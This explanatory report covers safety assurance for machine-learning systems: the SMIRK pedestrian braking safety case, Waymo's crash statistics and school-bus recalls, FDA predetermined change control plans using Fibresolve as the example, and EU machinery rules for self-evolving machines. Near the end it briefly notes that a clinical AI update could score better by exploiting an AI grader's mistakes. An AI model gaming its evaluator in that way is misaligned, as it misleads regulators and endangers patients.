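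Two committees, EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, are jointly developing an industry standard for the detailed methods, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) used their draft work to build an assurance case, a structured argument of the same kind as a safety case, for ACAS Xu. The standard had not yet been published, so the argument could show only how a manufacturer might comply. Damour and colleagues had drawn on the same committee work for an assurance case of about 120 elements. Its main premise is that agreement with a table the authorities recognise shows that the system is safe, but the case includes the objection that such agreement may not be enough. They responded by flying both designs through the same simulated encounters and comparing the results.

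## Pedestrian detection for automatic braking, and driverless taxis in service

Pedestrian braking has no equivalent of the table that the ACAS Xu networks were built to copy, so developers have to base their safety argument on samples: test images, simulated encounters and miles on the road. SMIRK, a research demonstrator, has a complete published safety case but has never controlled a real car. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 270 million miles and have a public record of crashes and recalls.

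### A safety case for one network

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for country roads. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe how they built it in a driving simulator with Swedish industrial partners. They published the code, the data and the safety case, and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

When the car's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If it detects one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian floating in the air. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

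The researchers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York and described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages begin with the hazards of the whole system and continue through requirements, data, training and verification to deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument, and a complete application produces 34 pieces of evidence. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is meant for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. It therefore suits a fixed model like SMIRK's, but not a product that learns in operation.

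Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain very small, but the safety case was still large. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road with clear markings and open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### From the hazard to the numbers

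A workshop with all the partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake when it should not (ghost braking). Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and this one system requirement covers both hazards. The researchers derived two requirements for the machine-learning component from it. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

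They then added numerical requirements that a test could check. Within 80 metres, roughly the distance a car covers in four seconds at 70 km/h, the component must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and make false detections in no more than 0.1% of images. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. It must also locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images a second.

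The permitted 7% miss rate applies to single images. At ten images a second, the network has up to 40 chances to detect a pedestrian in the four seconds before a collision, so scattered misses matter little. Several misses in a row are more dangerous, and a further requirement limits how many can occur in any five consecutive images.

Borg and colleagues adapted these targets from earlier research and took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that the numbers were workable for SMIRK, but did not derive them from a tolerable number of accidents. A carmaker would have to work out how the targets relate to accidents, because they concern errors per image and a regulator cares about people hit per million miles.

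### Data, training and the check for unfamiliar inputs

Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, completeness meant, among other things, including images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. Accuracy meant that the labelled box around a pedestrian had to contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary.

The simulator had eight suitable human figures. The researchers ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road. They divided the figures among three data sets so that no figure from the training data appeared in a test. The developers trained the network on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, plus the cylinder. The final verification set contained a woman in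 business clothes, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids. Engineers from a partner company that had not helped develop the network ran the verification.

The pedestrian detector is an existing open-source network, YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters. It draws a box around each possible pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score. The developers set the detection threshold at 0.448, which kept false detections within the 0.1% limit on their own data.

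The check for unfamiliar inputs uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds pictures like those in its training data well and others badly, so a large difference between original and copy suggests an unfamiliar input. The autoencoder is therefore a runtime monitor, though an unusual one because it is itself a trained network. The researchers first gave it whole images. This approach showed promise for detecting nightfall or fog, but a cone on the road made too little difference against the background. The final version examines only the area around the detected object. It still could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so the researchers switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

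### What the tests found

The verification set had 208,884 images. The table gives the main results for the detector alone and with the check.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
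| Groups of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, so SMIRK needs the check. The check rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The last row is a problem for the safety case because, with the check on, SMIRK fails the written requirement that 99% of five-image groups contain no more than one miss. It meets only the looser limit of 3% that Borg and colleagues used to judge the results.

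The road worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. He was the only man in the verification set, and misses of male pedestrians rose from 54 to 2,600. Misses of the woman rose from 74 to 87, and misses of the child from 4,126 to 4,329, mostly at distances beyond SMIRK's range. The check had been trained on people in casual and business clothes, so it probably rejected the road worker because of his work clothes. Rejecting him was correct in the sense that he did not resemble the training data, but road workers belong to SMIRK's operational design domain, so SMIRK still has to detect them.

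The error rate per image may also understate this problem. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so an error on one image could prevent braking altogether.

Tests of the complete system were more encouraging. The researchers chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. They also chose 13 scenarios with other objects, and repeated the scenarios with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for the other objects. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, including four with the road worker, it always braked at the first opportunity.

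Two of these 25 still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran toward a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking reduced the impact speed from 11 metres per second to 3. SMIRK passed both tests because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid every collision. An assessor would have to decide whether the remaining collisions are acceptable, because image-level scores cannot determine that.

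### What the simulator could not show

Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of simulated evidence. Real roads contain signs, animals, shadows and rubbish, which help a network learn what is not a pedestrian. In the simulator, nothing appears unless someone scripts it, and the scenes hardly vary apart from the clouds. The detector learned to distinguish people from simple shapes only after the researchers added cylinders to its training data. Nobody yet knows how to specify enough of these negative examples for a simulator.

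The radar evidence has a similar weakness. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every shape had the same simple spherical one. More realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. The researchers expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but think the data and deployment stages would change the most. They also left open how the safety case would change if SMIRK ran in the same car as other driver assistance systems.

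### How three car standards divide the task

Different car safety standards cover SMIRK's possible failures, depending on the cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a software crash. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when SMIRK fails to recognise a road worker. It also covers misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee, but excludes deliberate attacks.

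ISO 21448 divides dangerous scenarios into known and unknown ones. Developers test the known scenarios against the requirements, then explore to find unknown ones. They must assess each scenario they find and, if the risk is too high, remove the scenario by changing the function. They must also estimate how likely the car is to meet the dangerous scenarios that remain unknown.

Neither standard gives detailed instructions for choosing training data or evaluating a trained model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers both, but SMIRK predates it and took much of that guidance from AMLAS instead. Borg and colleagues found that AMLAS and ISO 21448 work well together, because ISO 21448 covers the whole system of sensors, algorithms and brakes, while AMLAS requires specific evidence about the model. A carmaker needs all of this guidance, since a missed pedestrian could result from a broken cable,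 an unsuitable function or a gap in the training data.

### How much driving without a failure is enough

Driving is one way to estimate the risk from unknown scenarios. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then

P(no failure) = e^(−rn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r per mile, a developer needs to drive n miles without a failure, where n is large enough that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That chance is e^(−rn), and setting it to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. The required distance is therefore about 3/r miles.

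Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show that a driverless car does better, its developer would need about 14.3 million miles (3 ÷ 0.21) without such a crash. If one crash occurred, it would need about 22.6 million miles.

Claims about rarer events require much more driving. To show a fatal crash rate below one per 100 million miles, a round number for illustration, the developer would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Similar arithmetic applies to scenario tests. SMIRK braked for the road worker in four scenarios and four variants. Even if these eight were a random sample of encounters, they would support only a claim that SMIRK fails in fewer than about one in three encounters.

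The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, so strictly the count starts again with each software release. In its four longest-served areas, Waymo drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If the whole fleet ran one release, it could cover 14.3 million miles in about four weeks. The 300 million miles would take more than a year and a half, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then.

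### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports these crash rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
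| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures imply that Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

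Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation, and peer-reviewed papers describe the method.

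Waymo corrects the any-injury benchmark for human crashes that police never hear about, using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%, so the main result does not depend on it. However, Waymo did use the corrected benchmark for its September 2026 announcement that at least 841 people had avoided injury, a figure that is an estimate of crashes that did not happen rather than a count of people.

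According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Matching the benchmark to those roads makes the comparison fairer, but it still covers only those places. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day and has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says the benchmark measures current traffic, and that it lacks the mileage data to calculate a rate for sober drivers. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re addressed the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo helped to produce that study, but NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school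 buses* (2025) mentions independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that also support its safety claims. The difference in injury crashes on city streets is too large for these objections to explain.

Even so, a low crash rate does not show that the cars handle every dangerous situation properly, because a car can behave dangerously many times before anyone gets hurt.

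### The school buses

When a school bus in Texas stops with red lights flashing and a stop arm extended, drivers must stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on before the arm folded back. Waymo found the event by monitoring its cars in service, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The same month, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

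Austin's school district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. NPR reported that in one Austin case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Nobody was injured.

The cause was a conflict between two reasonable aims. Waymo's cars had to stop for school buses, but Waymo had also designed them to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains, from the recall documents, that a car that had stopped for a bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The sensors for detecting people kept working throughout. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which arises without a component failing.

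The recall applied to software released from 20 August 2025 until just before the release of 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the problem. Waymo assesses each release before putting it on public roads, so its tests either did not include this situation or did not reveal the behaviour. Monitoring, bus cameras and police citations, which record how the cars drive, revealed the problem within about a month of service. The crash comparison could not have revealed it, because the violations caused no crashes.

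### After the fix

Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November, before it filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers in this important area".

The Austin district disagreed, writing in a letter quoted by Government Technology that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school travel times. Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that the district recorded at least one more violation after 17 November and that Waymo declined the request.

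On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles would not have helped, because the car had stopped correctly and a person then gave it the wrong information. A safety case for the taxi service therefore has to cover the remote assistants as well as the software. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of this and similar incidents.

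The same month, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had left a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, and the child reported minor injuries. SMIRK's safety case excludes this situation because it assumes a road with no other traffic.

In November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of whether Waymo's 2025 recall had solved the school bus problem, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The review covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Closer scrutiny and more miles driven may explain some of the later reports, but the reports are hard to reconcile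 with a complete fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

That reply is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it. A better test would apply the rule of three to encounters with stopped school buses instead of miles. To claim that its cars fail at fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation, all with the corrected software. It would also need to know how often human drivers fail before claiming that its cars do better.

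Service data exposed other gaps in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's May recall of its software because cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another recall in June, because cars were driving at speed through construction zones on freeways. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so its 271 million miles contain no evidence about that hazard.

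## Medical devices whose updates are approved in advance

Waymo assesses its own software releases and then sends them to its cars. But a company that sells diagnostic software in the United States needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it markets the product, and significant changes ordinarily need another submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For most AI devices, the submission is a 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk devices go through the stricter premarket approval process, and changes to them need a supplement to that approval.

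This arrangement is awkward for machine learning. Hospitals buy new scanners, the mix of patients changes, and a company can often improve an old model by training it on more data. If every significant improvement requires months of review, the company has a reason to leave the old model in use.

In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a company describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. The device still runs a fixed model at any given time, and the plan governs how one fixed model replaces another.

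### What a plan contains

The FDA introduced the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave it a legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and the current edition in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what the FDA expects to see from companies.

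The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan with three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol explains how the company will develop, validate and introduce them. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will control those risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling and the company's quality system.

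Under the guidance, companies should state whether software or people will make a change, and whether the change will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals or patients. Automatic and local updates are therefore possible in principle, but they must follow the tests in the plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

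A company that departs from its plan needs a new submission only if the departure makes a major change to the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it skips a required submission, the product becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it unlawful to sell.

### Fibresolve's plan

Fibresolve, from the Californian company Imvaria, analyses computed tomography (CT) scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung-scarring disease that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 others. It reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". Specialists consider the result along with the patient's history and other tests before deciding on an invasive procedure such as a surgical biopsy.

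The FDA authorised the original version in 2024 through the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device. In a test on 300 patients, Fibresolve detected 41% of those with IPF (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no IPF finding for 87% of the others (its specificity). A panel of experts who had not seen the results of invasive tests had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 96%. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* concludes that the device offers "a small probable benefit". Because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, the FDA also required a post-market study on modern images.

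Imvaria applied to add a change control plan in June 2025, and the FDA (2025) cleared it on 7 November. The plan allows three kinds of change:

- Imvaria may change the model's architecture.
- It may train the model on new data.
- It may add inputs other than images, such as age, sex and the results of breathing tests, as long as it keeps the original CT input and shows which inputs contributed to the result.

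The required tests are almost the same for all three. Imvaria must show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the previous one, using the statistical standards from the original clearance. It must evaluate the model on a test dataset and run ordinary software tests on the product code. The main risk in each case is that the new version performs worse or works for a narrower range of patients.

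Other changes would fall outside the plan. Fibresolve cannot be used to rule out IPF, and its users must be clinicians qualified in lung disease. Imvaria therefore could not use the plan to sell Fibresolve as a screening test for family doctors, however well a retrained model performed.

According to the public summary, performance must be at least "non-inferior". The summary does not give the margin by which a new version may be worse and still pass, although this margin largely determines how strict the plan is.

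### How a floor accepts or rejects an update

Suppose a company tests an updated model on 400 people who have a disease, and the model detects 360 of them. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 400 patients would probably give a slightly different figure. A simple formula for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval allows for this:

0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.87

The data are therefore consistent with a true sensitivity as low as about 87%. If the plan sets a floor of 85% and requires the lower bound to be above it, the update passes. The table applies the same rule to other results, using the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples.

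| Diseased cases | Detected | Measured sensitivity | Lower bound | Result with an 85% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 90% | 87% | Accept |
| 400 | 352 | 88% | 84% | Reject |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% | Reject |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% | Reject |

The second update fails even though its measured sensitivity is above the floor. The last two fail because they have too few cases, which is a particular problem for updates that differ between hospitals. A hospital that sees 20 patients with the disease in a year cannot show from its own data that its local version meets the floor. The company would have to combine data from many hospitals, which shows how well the update method works on average but gives much less information about any one hospital's version.

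The rule also rejects some good updates. With 400 cases, a model whose true sensitivity is 88% would fail more often than it passed. Testing on more patients would reduce these mistakes, but collecting confirmed diagnoses is expensive, especially for a rare disease.

A plan can also compare the new version with the old one. In a non-inferiority test, the company chooses a margin in advance and has to show that any loss of performance is smaller than this margin. Each update could still pass while being slightly worse than the last, so losses could add up over several versions. Setting a fixed minimum for performance or comparing every version with the original limits the total loss.

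### The first update

In July 2026, Imvaria published results for version 2 of Fibresolve. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company added a second neural network, which uses the CT scan together with age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath). The device combines both networks' outputs. If the additional information is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

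The paper gives the numbers that the public summary of the plan leaves out. Sensitivity had to be above 30% and specificity above 80%, and neither could be more than 10 percentage points lower than in version 1. Imvaria ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, 83 of whom had IPF.

| Measure, all 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
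| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It detected three more patients with IPF than version 1 and gave three fewer false alarms. The versions disagreed about 10 patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The results therefore support the claim that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but they do not establish that it is better. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were not statistically significant. Each version detected only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients whose lung function was still good.

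The limits are lenient. A drop of 10 points from 41% would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients whom Fibresolve now detects. The 80% floor for specificity comes from the original study, and a plan that reuses such standards can carry over their weaknesses. In that study, Imvaria compared specificity with this fixed value and sensitivity with the expert panel. The FDA had objected to this combination because it favoured the device in both comparisons.

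The result also depends on which patients are included. Fibresolve's label restricts it to scans with slices no thicker than 3 millimetres, and only 137 of the 300 patients had such scans. In that group, version 2 had a specificity of 84.5%, with a lower bound of 76.0%. It would have failed a test that required the lower bound to exceed 80% for the scans the product is meant to read. Version 1 would have failed too, with a lower bound of 73.7%, so the update did not cause the failure.

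The FDA's documents show that it cleared the plan in November 2025, as an addition to the existing device. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues instead write that the FDA authorised the plan as part of the original 2024 decision.

### Testing every update on the same patients

Imvaria ran both versions on the same patients so that differences between groups of patients could not distort the result. The study's one-sided test considers only how much worse the new version might be. If the company had tested the versions on two separate groups of the same size and measured the same improvement, a loss of up to about 9 points in sensitivity would have remained plausible under that test. Version 2 would then have met the 10-point limit only narrowly.

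However, a company can make this kind of paired comparison by running both versions on new patients' scans. Imvaria instead reused patients from the original study. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list this as a limitation, but defend the method as far more efficient than a new clinical study for each revision. This defence is reasonable for one update, particularly since none of the test patients were in the training data, but it weakens with each further update tested on the same 300 people.

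One reason is that a candidate can pass by luck. A candidate whose true sensitivity is exactly at the 85% floor has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of passing. If the company tries 20 such candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40%. A test on new patients would probably expose the lucky candidate, but repeating the test on the same patients would not, because a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same scan.

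Choosing the best candidate also inflates its score. Suppose the current model detects 340 of 400 diseased cases, and the company develops 20 alternatives that are no better. Each alternative disagrees with the current model on 40 of those cases, and the two are equally likely to be right. The best of the 20 will typically appear to detect about 12 more cases than the current model, so its measured sensitivity will be 88%, even though it will still detect 85% in ordinary use.

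Developers who see which patients a model missed may unintentionally adjust the next version to detect those patients without helping anyone else. The FDA's guidance therefore calls for sequestered test data, which developers cannot see, and a justified reference standard, meaning a sound way to decide the correct diagnosis, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). Sequestering the data helps less if developers still receive a detailed score after every attempt. A stricter plan could limit the number of attempts, record the failures and regularly replace some of the test patients.

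Reusing the original test set also preserves any gaps in it. If Imvaria keeps testing updates on the same 300 patients, the results will not show how Fibresolve performs on images from newer scanners. The study that the FDA required after authorisation could fill that gap, and its patients would make a better test set for version 3.

Deciding which answer is correct is harder for devices that generate text. A company may use a language model to grade the answers, and an update could then score better by exploiting the grader's mistakes. A 2026 FDA discussion paper considers independent AI graders but does not say what evidence should support an update selected by one, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, which proposes that companies document a separate clinical evaluation of each such update.

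### How many devices have plans

Few companies use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them (5.4%). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues called this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience did not seem to explain the low number. Dabek and colleagues concluded that there must be barriers nobody has yet identified.

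The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) warns that including a plan for later updates makes the initial submission more complex for both the company and the regulator, and that countries differ in how they have adopted such plans. A company has to do the extra work before it knows which updates will be useful. If it expects to change its model only once, an ordinary submission then may take less work.

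Use of these plans may be growing in radiology, which accounts for most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. Most of the planned changes were to retrain on new data, make the device compatible with more equipment or optimise the algorithm.

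Companies make these changes between versions. Marketed AI devices are generally locked after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for managing medical AI after it reaches the market. There may be exceptions, but the reported findings of the two surveys do not include a device that learns continuously in use.

### What the public can check

Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public documents disclose about each plan. About 90% listed the permitted changes, 83% described the modification protocol and 72% included an impact assessment. About 74% explained how the company would tell users about a change, most often through the label or instructions. However, a document could be counted for merely mentioning an element. Fibresolve's summary describes its changes, tests and risks, but a reader cannot tell from it that the permitted loss is 10 points.

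The radiology preprint used a more detailed scale based on the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to the maximum of 8, with an average of 5. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the public summary disagreed, so the researchers had to resolve the differences by hand. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining. The researchers want the FDA to make standardised reporting of these controls a condition of authorising a plan.

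Without monitoring, a gradual decline in performance may go unnoticed. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture such a decline because it is not a reportable event. If a hospital's new scanner reduced a model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, doctors would see more "inconclusive" results or missed cases, but might have no single incident to report. A plan that only allows retraining would not require anyone to check for the decline.

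The FDA sees more than the public does, because it reviews the plan before authorising it. In its letter to Imvaria, it told the company that it must review, approve and document design changes even when they need no new submission. Thin public summaries therefore do not prove that the reviews were thin. The FDA also recently denied a petition to drop the 510(k) review requirement for software that helps detect disease in images. The radiology preprint presents this as support for change control plans as the preferred way to manage updates.

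Imvaria responds that the plan provides safeguards while bringing improvements to patients sooner. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the process includes continuous monitoring for declining performance, although the FDA's summary gives no figures for this monitoring. They keep the full architecture and training procedure confidential. The company published the limits and results for version 2, disclosing more than the FDA's summary did. But company researchers took part in the study, so its results are not an independent check.

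These plans cover only changes a company can foresee, and more disclosure would not remove that basic restriction. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that developers of innovative AI often cannot predict their changes when they apply. This difficulty would also affect the European Union's exception for changes planned in advance.

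## European Union rules for machines that change their own behaviour

The FDA's change control plans govern how one fixed model replaces another, while European machinery law also covers products that change themselves after sale. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for most machines with moving parts, from chainsaws to factory robots. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

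Suppose a robot arm packs boxes in a factory, and a neural network uses camera images of the floor around the arm to stop it when a person comes near. The manufacturer's duties depend on whether this network stays fixed, is retrained or keeps learning while in use.

### What a self-evolving machine must do

The Regulation has special requirements for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can work with some autonomy. Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess both the hazards it has on the day of sale and those that will foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves as intended.

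The control system must then keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If the arm learned to save two seconds per box by swinging across the aisle, the control system would have to prevent that movement. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The Regulation does not specify a method, but restoring an earlier version of the network is an obvious one. Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

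The strictest rule on learning applies to every control system. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. For example, the arm may not learn to ignore people who stand still, though it may learn a faster way to stack boxes.

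Self-evolving machines must be able to record data on the decisions of their safety software, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data remain available for a year. All machines must be able to log interventions and uploaded versions of safety software, and keep each entry for five years. Authorities can request both kinds of record to check compliance.

These records may not be enough to investigate an accident. If the detector adapts every night on the arm's own computer, nobody uploads a new version, so the five-year log may not contain the network that missed a worker. A separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence that its software has been modified, but that evidence may not include a copy of the modified network, so a careful manufacturer would save every version.

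### Who assesses the machine

Manufacturers of most machines assess their own products and declare that they comply. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. Part A of the annex contains six categories for which, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains, assessment by a third party is compulsory. The others include vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools, but two concern machine learning:

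- safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions;
- machines with such systems built in, though only the built-in system needs the third-party assessment.

The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. It can examine a specimen of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit.

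For the categories in Part B of the annex, the manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. These are European standards whose references the Commission has published in the Official Journal, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. A manufacturer can assess such a device without a notified body only if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant requirements. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), an industry association asked whether manufacturers would be exempt from third-party assessment if the standards were late. The Commission replied that this would not be legally possible.

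### The dispute over fixed models

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether Part A covers a network that was trained only before sale, as most are.

Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and assurance services, argues that the Regulation's rules for machines that change their own behaviour apply to systems that can adapt, whether or not they keep learning after sale. It reasons that a fixed network still responds to situations nobody programmed it for, and that its behaviour is hard to predict because it was learned. Intertek would even include a model trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. It mentions expert interpretations but names none, and it cites no official guidance for this reading.

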